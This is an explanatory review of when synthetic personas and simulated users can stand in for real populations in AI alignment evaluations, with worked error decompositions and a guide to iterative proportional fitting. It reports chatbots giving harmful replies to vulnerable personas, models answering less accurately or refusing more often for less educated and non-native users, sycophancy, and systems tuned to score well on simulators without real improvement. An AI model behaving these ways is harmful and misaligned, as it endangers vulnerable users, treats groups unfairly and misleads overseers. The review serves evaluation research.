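# When synthetic users can stand in for real populations in AI alignment evaluation

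## Personas, simulated users and synthetic populations

A synthetic test population is a set of artificial people that researchers use to evaluate an AI system in place of real people. The target population is the real people the evaluation is meant to support a claim about, such as adults in the United States or teenagers who talk to a chatbot about self-harm. Each artificial person starts as a profile, a list of attributes such as age, education and dialect. A persona is a text, based on the profile, that tells a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) whom to play. The system under test is the AI model or agent whose behaviour the evaluation measures. It is often a language model too, so a single evaluation may use one model to play the user, another to reply and a third to grade the replies.

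Alignment evaluations measure how an AI system behaves rather than how capable it is. Some measure harmful compliance, or how often a system gives help or encouragement that could hurt someone. Others measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, or unequal treatment, where some groups of users get worse answers. Still others measure pluralistic alignment, or how well a system's answers fit the values of different people.

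Any of these results can depend on who the user is. Unequal treatment is by definition a difference between users, and fit with people's values means little unless those people are specified. Sycophancy can also depend on the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) measures "perspective sycophancy" by having users rate, on a four-point scale, how closely a model's political explanation reflects their own views. The same explanation can therefore score high with one user and low with another.

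The rate of harmful replies also varies with the user. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, had nine personas talk to Replika, a companion app. The personas represented people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and members of the "incel" community. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful, but the rate reached 62.5% when personas with eating disorders talked about compensating for food, and 31.2% when incel personas talked about violence. Each of these higher rates comes from scenarios written for one type of persona, so the effect of the persona can't be separated from the effect of the topic.

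But identity does not always matter. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) compared how six models responded to the same posts from people in distress when the writer disclosed different identities. With one exception, the models' refusal rates for writers from marginalized and majority groups differed by no more than 2%. The choice of model mattered far more. The share of responses with at least one flagged risk ranged from 11–15% for Gemini-3.8-Flash to 48–61% for MedGemma.

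### Three ways to use a persona

In the simplest design, the evaluator puts a few lines about the user before a test question and checks whether the model's answer changes. No language model plays the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) used this design in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, with 1,817 multiple-choice questions, some about common misconceptions and the rest from science exams. Their short bios varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin, and a run with no bio was the control. On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers. Claude Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the bio described a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.61% with no bio. These models date from 2024, and the figures are out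 of date. Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that the bios they generated caricature the people described, which may have exaggerated the effect.

Simulated raters judge outputs. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built 1,586 of them to test pluralistic alignment. They sampled attributes from individual records in the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, used GPT-4 to remove inconsistent combinations (about 8.5%), and added personality scores, core values and quirks. They then took 3,868 contentious questions from PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with chatbots. For each persona and question paired, GPT-4 wrote an answer without seeing the persona, then rewrote it to suit the persona. The dataset records the persona as preferring the rewrite. With 200 pairs of answers per persona, it holds 317,200 preferences.

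Castricato and colleagues checked GPT-4's role-play by recruiting 80 people and giving each a persona to imitate. Agreement between GPT-4's choices and theirs was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Because the 80 people were also role-playing, the result suggests that people and GPT-4 imagine a given persona similarly, possibly because they share a stereotype. It is weak evidence about how real people with that profile would choose.

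A simulated rater with no persona still reflects some groups' judgments better than others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared the judgments of 23 language models with those of 971 human annotators on how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. Without a persona, the models best matched White and college-educated annotators.

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person in conversation with the system under test. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley et al., 2026) uses 100 simulated users to test how chatbots respond to people who may be thinking of suicide. Clinicians set the mix of suicide risk at 30% high, 30% medium, 30% low and 10% none. The researchers assigned other characteristics, such as age, gender, financial stress and social isolation, at random and independently of one another. Each simulated user talks to the chatbot for up to 30 turns.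 A grading model then answers up to 35 questions about the transcript, most of them yes-or-no.

Early simulated users wrote grammatical, multi-paragraph messages and thanked the chatbot profusely, so Belli and colleagues added style instructions and told the simulated users to leave once the conversation stopped being useful. They also left race out of the personas and withheld names from the model because they feared it would play a stereotype. Clinicians who graded the same simulated conversations agreed with the grading model at least as well as with one another (0.77 on a chance-corrected scale). This agreement supports the grading step, but it doesn't show whether people at risk of suicide talk the way these simulated users do.

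### Why evaluators use artificial people

*PersonaEval* (Liu, Wen et al., 2026) lists cost, recruitment burden and slow iteration as the reasons studies with real users fit badly into early development. Its system runs personas through surveys, chatbots and websites in parallel, with 50 personas for each application. Speed is especially important because developers release new models every few weeks, and each release needs testing again.

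Repeatability is a more scientific reason to use personas. PRISM's preferences come from real people responding to particular models, and Castricato and colleagues point out that nobody can test a new model on those people in the same setting. A developer can test every new model on the same set of personas. Even if the personas are somewhat unrealistic, this helps the developer compare two versions of a system, as long as the flaw affects both versions alike.

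Some tests would also be hard to justify with real participants, such as having suicidal people talk to a chatbot to find out whether it encourages suicide. Researchers could instead pay healthy people to pretend to be suicidal, but Belli and colleagues rejected this option because it raises its own ethical questions, costs a lot and does not scale.

These reasons make artificial people convenient, but they don't show whether the results hold for real people. To test that, researchers need to compare the simulation with a human reference sample, a group of real people who do the same task. Liu and colleagues call studies with real users the most reliable way to measure human experience and leave calibration against human data to future work.

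### Two research traditions

Artificial populations are much older than language models. Microsimulation, which models a society person by person or household by household, goes back to Orcutt's *A new type of socio-economic system* (1957). Economic models of the time predicted national totals, and Orcutt used a small example to show why totals can mislead. Suppose 100 people each turn an input X into an output Y, where Y is 0 if X is 0, and Y is 1 if X is 1 or 2. If everyone has an X of 1, the inputs and outputs both add up to 100. If half have 0 and half have 2, the inputs still add up to 100, but the outputs add up to only 50. A chatbot that fails only with certain users poses the same problem, because its overall failure rate depends on how many of those users there are, and a test with one "average" user could miss the failure.

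Orcutt therefore wanted enough simulated units to approximate the joint distribution of characteristics in the real population, which is how often each combination of characteristics occurs. A marginal distribution covers only one characteristic. The marginal distributions of age and living arrangement give the number of people over 65 and the number who live alone, but not the number over 65 who live alone.

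Complete individual records would supply the joint distribution directly, but they are not available for most populations. *An open-source and spatially diverse synthetic population dataset for agent-based modelling* (Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion, 2025) gives privacy as the reason and describes an artificial population of Ireland built to fill the gap. Transport planners had met the problem decades earlier. *Creating synthetic baseline populations* (Beckman, Baggerly and McKay, 1996) combined summary tables from the 1990 US census with a sample of individual records to create households for travel models. It used iterative proportional fitting (IPF), which rescales a sample table until its totals match known population totals. Governments use microsimulation to estimate how tax or benefit changes would affect different households, and other modellers build artificial populations to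 study epidemics and disasters. According to *Generation of Synthetic Populations in Social Simulations* (Chapuis, Taillandier and Drogoul, 2022), a synthetic population is never identical to its target. It holds only a limited set of attributes, and modellers design it to match chosen statistics of the real population.

Silicon sampling, a far younger practice, means having a language model answer a survey as a person with given demographic attributes (Kumagae and Kaneko, *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, 2026). *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) traces the idea to two 2023 studies: Horton's work on "homo silicus", in which language models took part in classic economics experiments, and one by Argyle and colleagues that gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real American survey respondents. Market researchers adopted it quickly, and *Answering the persona,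 not the person* (2026) notes that the research body Esomar has issued guidance for buyers of synthetic data.

The method has many critics. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) notes "multiple hot startups and hundreds of research papers" on the method but wonders why anyone thinks it is a good idea. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reported for the Pew Research Center that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

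Microsimulation researchers have spent decades developing methods to reduce composition error, which comes from having the wrong mix of profiles, but their simulated people act by equations and probability tables and cannot hold a conversation. Language models can simulate people who converse, but they introduce behaviour error, which comes from simulated people acting unlike real people with the same profile.

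Researchers have begun to combine personas with synthetic populations. For traffic simulation, *GTA* (2026) draws profiles from a weighted German mobility survey and has a language model write a persona for each. In *Animarium*, Degli Esposti (2026) generated 1,814,317 artificial residents of eleven Italian municipalities from published statistics and survey data, and included a layer that turns their records into personas. The demographic work is careful and well documented, but Degli Esposti explicitly leaves out of scope whether language models playing these residents behave like Italians.

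### What a review of 63 persona studies found

Alignment researchers have been slow to adopt the older tradition's habit of specifying whom the artificial people represent. The main evidence comes from *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025). The team searched for the word "persona" in the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI and language-processing venues between January 2023 and April 2025. They kept only full, peer-reviewed papers that tested at least one pretrained large language model. Two authors independently screened every paper, first by title and abstract and then in full, which left 63. Two researchers then coded each paper against a checklist revised after trial rounds.

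Of the 63 papers, 27 (43%) targeted an undifferentiated "general population". Another 25% targeted users of a particular platform, and only 5% targeted a healthcare population. In 22 papers (35%), there was explicit discussion of whether the personas were representative. Gender was the most common sociodemographic attribute, appearing in 25 papers, followed by age in 19 and race or ethnicity in 17. Thirty papers mentioned no such attribute in their main text. A third of the papers reused existing persona datasets unchanged. In 38 papers (60%), the interaction was fully constructed and unlike the way people use chatbots, for example when the prompt just stated the user's political views.

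The corpus covers persona research in general, and 11% of the papers simulate fictional or similar characters, for whom a representative sample makes little sense. The share of evaluations that should discuss representativeness but don't may therefore be lower than 65%. However, a paper could count as discussing representativeness merely by admitting that its personas are not representative. The search also missed preprints, workshop papers and any study that avoids the word "persona", so it probably excluded part of the silicon-sampling literature.

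Batzner and colleagues make six recommendations:

1. Define the task for which the personas are meant, and choose measures that suit it.
2. Name the demographic group that the personas represent.
3. Ground the attributes in census data, user statistics or similar evidence, and disclose which parts a language model wrote.
4. Discuss representativeness and realism of the interaction separately, since personas with accurate demographics can still sit in a setting that no real user would meet.
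5. Release the full set of personas and the code. Of the 63 papers, 44 linked to a code repository, but some repositories held only sample personas or incomplete scripts.
6. Disclose funding and say how the authors' own backgrounds may have shaped the design, which none of the 63 papers did in an explicit statement.

The choice of attributes depends on the task and population, so those come first. Dialect may matter a lot in a test of whether a chatbot understands a patient's description of symptoms, but hardly at all in a test of whether it agrees too readily with a user's politics.

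## What a stand-in must get right for each kind of claim

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. Let p(x) be the share of its real users who have profile x, and m(x) the rate at which the chatbot fails with them. The true failure rate is Σp·m, the sum over all profiles. A synthetic evaluation replaces both quantities. Profile x makes up a share q(x) of the simulated users, the chatbot fails with them at a rate m̂(x), and the evaluation reports Σq·m̂. Adding and subtracting Σq·m splits the error into two parts:

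Σq·m̂ − Σp·m = Σ(q − p)·m + Σq·(m̂ − m)

The composition error is Σ(q − p)·m, and the behaviour error is Σq·(m̂ − m). The behaviour error here counts unrealistic behaviour only if it changes how often the chatbot fails. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) point out in *When Synthetic Users Fail* that survey methodology similarly distinguishes representation error from measurement error.

The following example is invented. It divides a chatbot's users by age and by how often they go online.

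| Group (invented figures) | Real share | Share if age and internet use were independent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, online daily | 54% | 42% | 1% |
| Under 50, online less often | 6% | 18% | 3% |
| 50 and over, online daily | 16% | 28% | 3% |
| 50 and over, online less often | 24% | 12% | 10% |

With the real shares, the chatbot fails 3.6% of the time. An evaluator who knows only that 60% of users are under 50 and 70% are online daily might multiply these totals as if age and internet use were unrelated. Both totals would stay correct, but the group with the most failures would be half its real size, and the estimated failure rate would be 3.0%. Fitting the table to census and survey data can prevent this.

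Errors in behaviour can distort the estimate more than errors in the shares. If the evaluator has the correct shares, but the simulated older, infrequent internet users write more clearly than real ones, so that the chatbot fails with them 5% of the time instead of 10%, the estimated failure rate is 2.4%. If the evaluator also gets the shares wrong, the estimate is still 2.4%, because the group that behaves wrongly now has less weight in it. Correcting only the shares would therefore not improve the estimate.

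Errors can also cancel. With the independent shares and a simulated failure rate of 15% in the last group, the evaluation gives exactly 3.6%, the correct overall rate. A correct overall rate is weak evidence that the simulation is right about any particular group.

Whether an error counts as composition error or behaviour error depends on which attributes the profiles record. If they record only age, the independent table has no composition error, because its age shares are correct. But its older users go online more often than real older users, so the shortfall of 0.6 percentage points remains and now counts as behaviour error.

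The grader of the conversations adds its own errors. In the example, a grader that catches every failure but also flags 2% of the harmless conversations would give a measured rate of 5.5% when the true rate is 3.6%. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which compares simulated and real users of AI assistants, tested five language models as raters against human ratings and checked whether they favoured their own answers. Chance adds error too. With 1,000 conversations and a true rate of 3.6%, the 95% margin is about ±1.2 percentage points. Running more simulated conversations narrows that margin but does not change the composition, behaviour and grader errors.

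### Validity depends on the claim

Whether these errors matter depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, make this point about AI benchmarks in general, using a theory of validity from psychological and educational testing. In that theory, validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score, and the same test can support one conclusion and not another. They propose four steps:

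1. State the intended conclusion.
2. List the conditions under which it follows from the scores.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

The main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition. When researchers built a new test set using the same methods, models did about 11–14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores therefore support claims about which model is better far more firmly than claims about a model's error rate on photographs in general.

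Two papers apply similar reasoning to simulated people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) separates exploratory research, where a simulation helps to choose what to test on people, from confirmatory research, where the simulation replaces them. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses: exploring ideas, substituting for a human sample in a comparison, and predicting what a population will do. Kutzner and colleagues complain that researchers often cite evidence from the exploratory use to support prediction. All seven authors of this second paper work for, or received funding from, Artificial Societies, which develops commercial audience simulations.

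Both papers are about research on people, where the simulated answer is itself the result. In an alignment evaluation, only the users are simulated and the system under test is real, so some claims are easier to support than they would be in survey research.

A test with perfect simulated users may still not measure what its name suggests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines whether 56 capability and safety benchmarks agree with other tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and not with tests of something else (discriminant validity). A sycophancy score that mostly tracked general capability would fail the discriminant check, whether the users were real or simulated.

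### A failure can occur

A claim that a chatbot can produce a harmful reply needs only one realistic case. If a chatbot encourages a simulated user to starve herself, it could do the same to a real person who wrote the same messages. The evaluator doesn't need to match the population's mix of profiles or know how common such a person is. The harmful replies that Juneja and Lomidze drew from Replika are good evidence for this kind of claim.

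The case does have to be realistic. A simulated user who makes thirty near-identical demands in formal prose may find a failure that no real user would meet. But a clinician or someone else who knows the group can judge whether one transcript is realistic, which is much easier than validating a whole simulated population. A person should also read the conversations that an automated grader flags, since some will be false alarms.

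Finding no failure proves much less. After 300 simulated conversations with no failures, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but only for conversations like those in the test. Real users may write things that simulated users never write.

### The test covered a range of users

For this claim, the test must include every kind of user who matters, but their proportions don't have to match those in the real population. *Measurement Without Validity* calls the general requirement content validity, meaning that an evaluation covers the full scope of its subject and not only the part that is easy to measure.

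Random sampling is a poor way to cover rare groups. If a combination of attributes describes 1% of the population, a random draw of 100 personas has a 37% chance of missing it. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the number of personas in each group, but must then reweight the results to get the overall average. With equal numbers from the four invented groups, the unweighted failure rate is 4.25% instead of 3.6%. *VERA-MH* also fixes its mix of suicide risk, so it suits a test of range, but its overall score does not estimate how a chatbot treats its actual users.

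Different profiles are also not enough if the simulated users all behave alike. Kutzner and colleagues cite evidence that models trained to answer helpfully have trouble imitating people who can't do something. A simulated user may understand every instruction even though its profile describes someone who finds computers confusing. The list of profiles then looks complete, but the test never includes a confused user. Kutzner and colleagues recommend choosing subgroups based on the decision at stake, before seeing any results, and reporting empty subgroups instead of dropping them.

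### System A beats system B

Errors that both systems share matter less here. For example, if system A is better than system B in every group, the wrong mix of profiles cannot reverse the result.

Using the wrong shares can reverse the ranking of two systems if each is better for different people. Suppose system A is the chatbot in the invented example, and system B fails at rates of 2, 4, 4 and 6% in the same four groups. B's overall failure rate is 3.4% with either set of shares. A's is 3.6% with the real shares and 3.0% with the independent ones, so B is better for the real population, but A scores better in the synthetic evaluation.

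Search engines provide some of the best evidence on rankings, because human assessors have already judged their results. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) used a simulated searcher to rank twelve search systems and compared its ranking with one based on judgments by assessors from NIST, the US standards institute. Agreement on Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.66, 0.91 and 0.91 on three sets of conversations. Agreement was lower among the six most similar systems, at 0.33 on the first set, which could be chance, and 0.87 on the second.

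The ranking came from a language model's judgments of the retrieved passages, and it held up when the researchers removed the persona. It is therefore weak evidence that simulated users would rank chatbots correctly by talking to them.

A lifelike simulator does not necessarily rank systems well, either. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared the two properties across 48 runs of simulators that click on search results. The accuracy of the ranking had almost no correlation with how easily a classifier could tell simulated sessions from real ones (r = 0.09). On one dataset, the simulator that was easiest to detect ranked the systems best, while one that clicked by position and ignored relevance did no better than chance. The search systems were artificial, but the result makes sense. A simulated user has to respond to the differences between systems to rank them, but it can be unrealistic in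 other ways.

Simulated users can bias a comparison between two systems if they are less realistic with one than with the other. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that real users push back more often when an assistant challenges them than when it agrees with them. Three of the simulators it tested behaved much like real users, but one GPT-based simulator pushed back equally often in both cases. With that simulator, an agreeable assistant would face far more resistance than it does in real use, and a blunt assistant only a little more. A sycophancy test comparing the two would therefore evaluate the agreeable assistant under less realistic conditions.

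### How common a failure is

To estimate a rate, synthetic users must have the right profiles in the right proportions and behave realistically in every group large enough to affect the result. The grader's errors must also be small compared with the rate, and errors from these different sources will cancel out only by chance.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to measure the failure rate per user or per conversation. Suppose that in the invented example, people who are online daily have five conversations with the chatbot for every one that the others have. The average user's failure rate is still 3.6%, but only about 2.0% of all conversations fail. A developer estimating its total number of harmful replies needs the rate per conversation, and census shares are the wrong weights for calculating it.

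The search study shows that a simulator can be useful for ranking and still get the level wrong. Where real users' queries found few relevant passages, a prompted simulator overestimated search quality by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. On turns where real users found no relevant passages, the simulator found at least one 57% of the time. Zerhoudi and colleagues detected no such bias after fine-tuning the simulator on real users' messages.

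Kutzner and colleagues set the strictest standard for predictive claims. They want researchers to compare what simulated people do with what real people did, separately for each relevant group. Agreement with survey answers is not enough, because people may not do what they say they will. They also ask for a comparison with simple baselines, such as a forecast from demographic averages. For chatbots, the equivalent evidence would be real conversations with users whose profiles are known. Few evaluators have such conversations, and those who do may have less need for simulated users.

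### Two groups get different treatment

Write e(x) for the behaviour error in group x, that is, m̂(x) − m(x). The simulated gap between groups a and b is then:

m̂(a) − m̂(b) = [m(a) − m(b)] + [e(a) − e(b)]

If the simulation is wrong by the same amount and in the same direction for both groups, the errors cancel and the gap between the groups is correct. Otherwise, the estimated gap is off by the difference between the errors. Suppose a chatbot fails 4% of the time with each of two equally large groups, but the simulated rates are 3% and 5%. The overall rate is still correct, but the simulated results show a gap of two percentage points that doesn't exist.

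Hullman and colleagues likewise argue that in regression analysis, errors that average zero still bias an estimate if they vary with the attribute under study. They cite a statistical exercise by Egami and colleagues in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate, yet 95% confidence intervals built on them contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

We should expect language models' errors to differ between groups. In Chen and colleagues' tests on survey questions, simulated gaps between groups were two to four times as large as the real ones. Chatbot evaluations may not show the same inflation, but a simulator that exaggerates group differences could easily make a fair system look unfair. A simulator that makes every user articulate could hide a real disparity. In the four-group example, halving the failure rate for older, infrequent internet users cuts the gap between them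 and younger daily users from nine percentage points to four.

Composition within each group matters too. In the example's real population, the chatbot fails with 7.2% of users aged 50 and over and 1.2% of younger users, a gap of 6.0 points. With the independent shares, the rates are 5.1% and 1.6%, a gap of only 3.5 points, even though both age groups are the right size and everyone behaves realistically.

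Tests that change only the writer's stated identity avoid most of these problems, because any systematic difference in the replies then comes from the system. But they support only the narrower claim that the system reacts to the label. They don't measure the gap between real groups, who also differ in what they ask and how they write.

### A change helped

A developer who updates a chatbot and reruns the evaluation is comparing two systems, so the stand-in must meet the conditions for a ranking. Two further problems arise.

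Simulated users may not stay the same people when the assistant they talk to changes. A persona leaves most of a person unspecified, and the language model fills in the rest from the conversation. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model may play a serious athlete if the coach is technical, and somebody less active if the coach speaks in general terms. One coach might then get a higher satisfaction score only because its user was easier to please. In a randomized trial with real people, the coach cannot change who the participants were beforehand.

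To detect this "user drift", Lin and colleagues asked simulated users about things the experiment could not have changed. In one test, users defined only by age and sex talked to an assistant that either praised or criticized a book or film, then answered questions about their race, citizenship and politics. For most of the models, the answers differed between the two conditions, although two of the smaller ones showed very little drift in the film test. The assistant's estimated effect also shifted as the researchers added attributes to the personas, then settled. Generic attributes such as income and education sometimes made the drift worse at first, while details related to the topic usually reduced it.

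The other problem is that developers may tune a system to score well with the simulator. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a role-playing language model earned higher scores in simulation, but people preferred it to the original only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58% of the time against the original. The assistant had only 3 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to leading models. Still, scores from a simulator that helped shape a system are poor evidence of whether the system improved. Testing the assistant with simulators not used in its training gave the same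 pattern as testing with people, so this is a cheap first check.

Simulated experiments also find effects too often. Hullman and colleagues report a replication of 156 psychology and management studies in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, depending on the model.

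### The Artificial Societies Benchmark

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to match tests to claims, with eleven tests in three domains. All four authors work for Artificial Societies, and the paper is a companion to the one by Kutzner and colleagues.

| Domain | Test | What the researchers compare with human data |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Repeated questions | How often people give the same answer twice |
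| | Linked questions | How often answers conflict with one another |
| | Paraphrased questions | How often a new wording changes the answer |
| | Perturbed surveys | How answers shift with the order or labels of the options |
| Construct validity | Item covariance | How closely answers within one questionnaire scale go together |
| | Independent criteria | How scores relate to a separate measure, such as numeracy |
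| | Distinct constructs | How well the answers keep different traits apart |
| External validity | Response distributions | How many people choose each answer |
| | Groups and individuals | The answers of particular subgroups and people |
| | Experimental effects | The direction and size of a treatment's effect |
| | Latent structure | Whether the same underlying dimensions explain the answers |

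The human data come from twenty sources, including national surveys, long-running panels, personality inventories and experiments. Chidichimo and colleagues gave nine language models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the questions and whatever profile information each source provided, usually for up to 512 people per task. They withheld the answers the models had to predict.

Most of the models were too consistent. In one dataset, people gave the same answer to a repeated personality question about 73% of the time. Seven of the nine models exceeded this average, and Gemma reached 99%. On paraphrased questions about values, people's answers agreed about 85% of the time, while eight models never changed an answer. This could matter for any alignment evaluation that tests whether a system copes with users who waver or contradict themselves.

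Success on one test did not carry over to others. Qwen came closest to matching the distribution of people's answers on a large personality survey, but in another dataset it endorsed opposite statements 24% of the time, compared with 8% for people. In an experiment that varied who delivered a policy argument, the average effect on people was 0.52 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The models' average errors ranged from 0.23 to 1.10 points, so several were as large as the effect. Richer profiles improved predictions for some models and may have worsened them for others.

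A statistical control in the benchmark shows the same problem as the four-group example. It used no language model and drew each answer separately from the human distribution, so it closely matched how people answered each question. But its correlations between personality traits were off by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.04 for a control that also modelled how answers vary together.

Chidichimo and colleagues publish a scorecard rather than a single pass mark, leave failed and missing estimates visible, and tell researchers to read the tests that their own analysis requires. Anyone claiming that simulated and human answers are equivalent has to set a tolerance for that use in advance. This is sensible because, in the invented example, a composition error of 0.6 percentage points would hardly matter to someone checking that a failure rate is below 10%, but it reverses the choice between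 systems A and B. The drawback is that researchers, or companies selling simulations, can pick the tests and tolerances that suit them unless they commit to them before seeing the results.

The company could gain if its own tests became the standard, which calls for some caution, although the results are unflattering to simulated respondents. A bigger limitation for alignment evaluation is that the tests cover answers to surveys and experiments, not conversations with a chatbot. They also do not check whether simulated people predict consequential actions, and some sources contain too few people to compare subgroups. In one source, only one of 400 combinations of question and group had enough respondents. Good results on these tests could support using simulated raters on similar questions, but simulated users who have to hold a conversation need separate evidence.

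## Building a table of profiles from census and survey data

Suppose the invented chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 600 are under 50 and 700 are online daily. These totals don't determine how many users aged 50 or over go online less than daily. The number could be anywhere from 0, if all 300 infrequent internet users are under 50, to 300, if everyone under 50 is online daily. In the example it is 240, twice the 120 expected if age and internet use were independent.

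The problem grows with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with four values each allow about a million combinations, but their separate totals supply only 30 independent shares. A persona dataset can therefore match every published total and still combine the attributes in the wrong proportions. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026) makes this point and audits the public dataset Nemotron-Personas-Korea against official statistics.

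Information about combinations of attributes has to come from individual records or published cross-tabulations, and both are scarce for small areas. *SPEW* (Gallagher, Richardson and colleagues, 2017) describes the data available in the United States. The Census Bureau releases individual records for about 1% of people, but only for areas that typically have more than 100,000 residents. For census tracts, which average about 4,000 residents, it publishes many single-attribute totals but few cross-tabulations. Many other countries publish less.

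### Iterative proportional fitting

Iterative proportional fitting (IPF), also called raking, takes the associations between attributes from a sample and the totals from a more complete source. *Estimating Population Attribute Values in a Table* (Lomax and Norman, 2016) traces its use in demography to Deming and Stephan, who worked on the 1940 US census. They had complete counts of some characteristics but cross-tabulations for only a sample of the population.

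Modellers call the sample table the seed. In the example, 134 users answer a survey, and IPF scales their answers up to the known totals:

| Stage (invented figures) | Under 50, online daily | Under 50, less often | 50 and over, online daily | 50 and over, less often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 54 | 8 | 24 | 48 |
| After the first row scaling | 522.6 | 77.4 | 133.3 | 266.7 |
| After the first column scaling | 557.7 | 67.5 | 142.3 | 232.5 |
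| After the second round | 545.3 | 62.1 | 154.7 | 237.9 |
| Limit | 540 | 60 | 160 | 240 |

1. Scale the rows, which here are the age groups. The seed has 62 people under 50 and needs 600, so multiply both of their cells by 600/62. It has 72 older people and needs 400, so multiply theirs by 400/72. The age totals are now correct, but 655.9 people are online daily instead of 700.
2. Scale the columns. Multiply both daily cells by 700/655.9 and both infrequent cells by 300/344.1. The internet totals are now correct, but 625.2 people are under 50.
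3. Repeat both steps until the cells stop changing by more than a chosen tolerance. Lomax and Norman suggest that half a person may be enough for population counts. After four rounds, every cell in the example is within half a person of its limit.

The row totals and column totals must add up to the same number, or the procedure will not converge. The sources must also use the same categories, but they often don't. Chapuis and colleagues note that the French statistical institute reports age in single years when it is crossed with gender, but only from 16 to 74 when crossed with professional status.

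IPF changes the totals but keeps the seed's odds ratio, which measures how strongly age and internet use are associated. In the seed, the odds of being online daily are 54 to 8, or 6.75, for people under 50 and 24 to 48, or 0.5, for older people, so the odds ratio is 13.5. Scaling a row multiplies both of its cells by the same factor and leaves its odds unchanged, while scaling the columns changes the odds in both rows by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. In the final table the odds are 9 and 0.67, and the ratio is still 13.5.

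Naszodi (2023), in *The iterative proportional fitting algorithm and the NM-method*, proves that iterative proportional fitting produces the table closest to the seed, out of all two-by-two tables with the required totals. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σp·ln(p/q), where p is a cell's share in the new table and q is its share in the seed. If the seed is a random sample of the target population, the fitted table is also the maximum-likelihood estimate.

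The seed doesn't have to be perfectly representative. The invented survey reached older users 1.5 times as often as younger ones, and infrequent internet users a third more often than daily ones. Each distortion scales whole rows or columns by the same factor, so IPF removes it.

IPF does not fully correct a distortion that affects only one combination of age and frequency of use. Suppose the survey ran online and only 12 of the 48 older, infrequent users answered. The odds ratio would fall to about 3.4, and IPF would end with about 181 such users instead of 240. The totals for age and frequency of use would still be correct, so checking them would not reveal the error. The chatbot's estimated failure rate would be 3.3% instead of 3.6%.

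*Zero patterns in multi-way binary contingency tables with uniform margins* (2025) shows that, with three or more attributes, IPF preserves the seed's conditional odds ratios but not, in general, its marginal ones. For example, IPF doesn't change the link between age and internet use within each level of education, but it can change that link in the population as a whole.

An old survey can also serve as a seed. The US National Academies describe using IPF to update an earlier joint distribution with newer totals, which retains some of the earlier structure. This is useful if the associations between variables change slowly. The link between age and experience with AI has probably changed a lot in the past few years, and IPF would retain the old link.

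### From a table to individual profiles

If an evaluator wants 100 personas, the fitted shares imply that 24 should be older, infrequent internet users. Drawing profiles at random would usually give between 16 and 32. Random drawing is still common. *A Simulation of Ageing and Care Accessibility in Italian Inner Areas* (2025) draws survey records with replacement, in proportion to their fitted weights, until it has, for example, 500 older people for each municipality.

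*GTA* uses a more exact method called truncate, replicate, sample. A record with a weight of 2.4 gets two copies and about a 40% chance of a third. For the Animarium populations, Degli Esposti used a similar rule to assign residents to census sections, giving leftover places to the sections with the largest fractional parts. The average error was 0.7 to 1.6 people per section, compared with about 9.6 for random draws.

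When modellers copy whole survey records, the copies include answers that weren't used in the fit. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026) fitted health survey records to census totals for age, race and ethnicity, gender, income and education. The records also included depression, smoking, insurance and six other health attributes. An evaluator can add attributes such as experience with AI in the same way, even if nobody publishes totals for them. But the fit corrects the distribution of these added attributes only to the extent that the fitted attributes predict them.

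### Alternatives to IPF

Several other methods build tables of profiles. They differ mainly in the data they need and in whether they can produce combinations of attributes that are absent from the sample.

| Method | What it needs | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial optimisation | Individual records and totals | A selection of whole, real records |
| Household-level fitting | Records of households with their members, and totals for both | Correct totals for people and households together |
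| Maximum entropy | Published totals and cross-tabulations | Profiles without any individual records |
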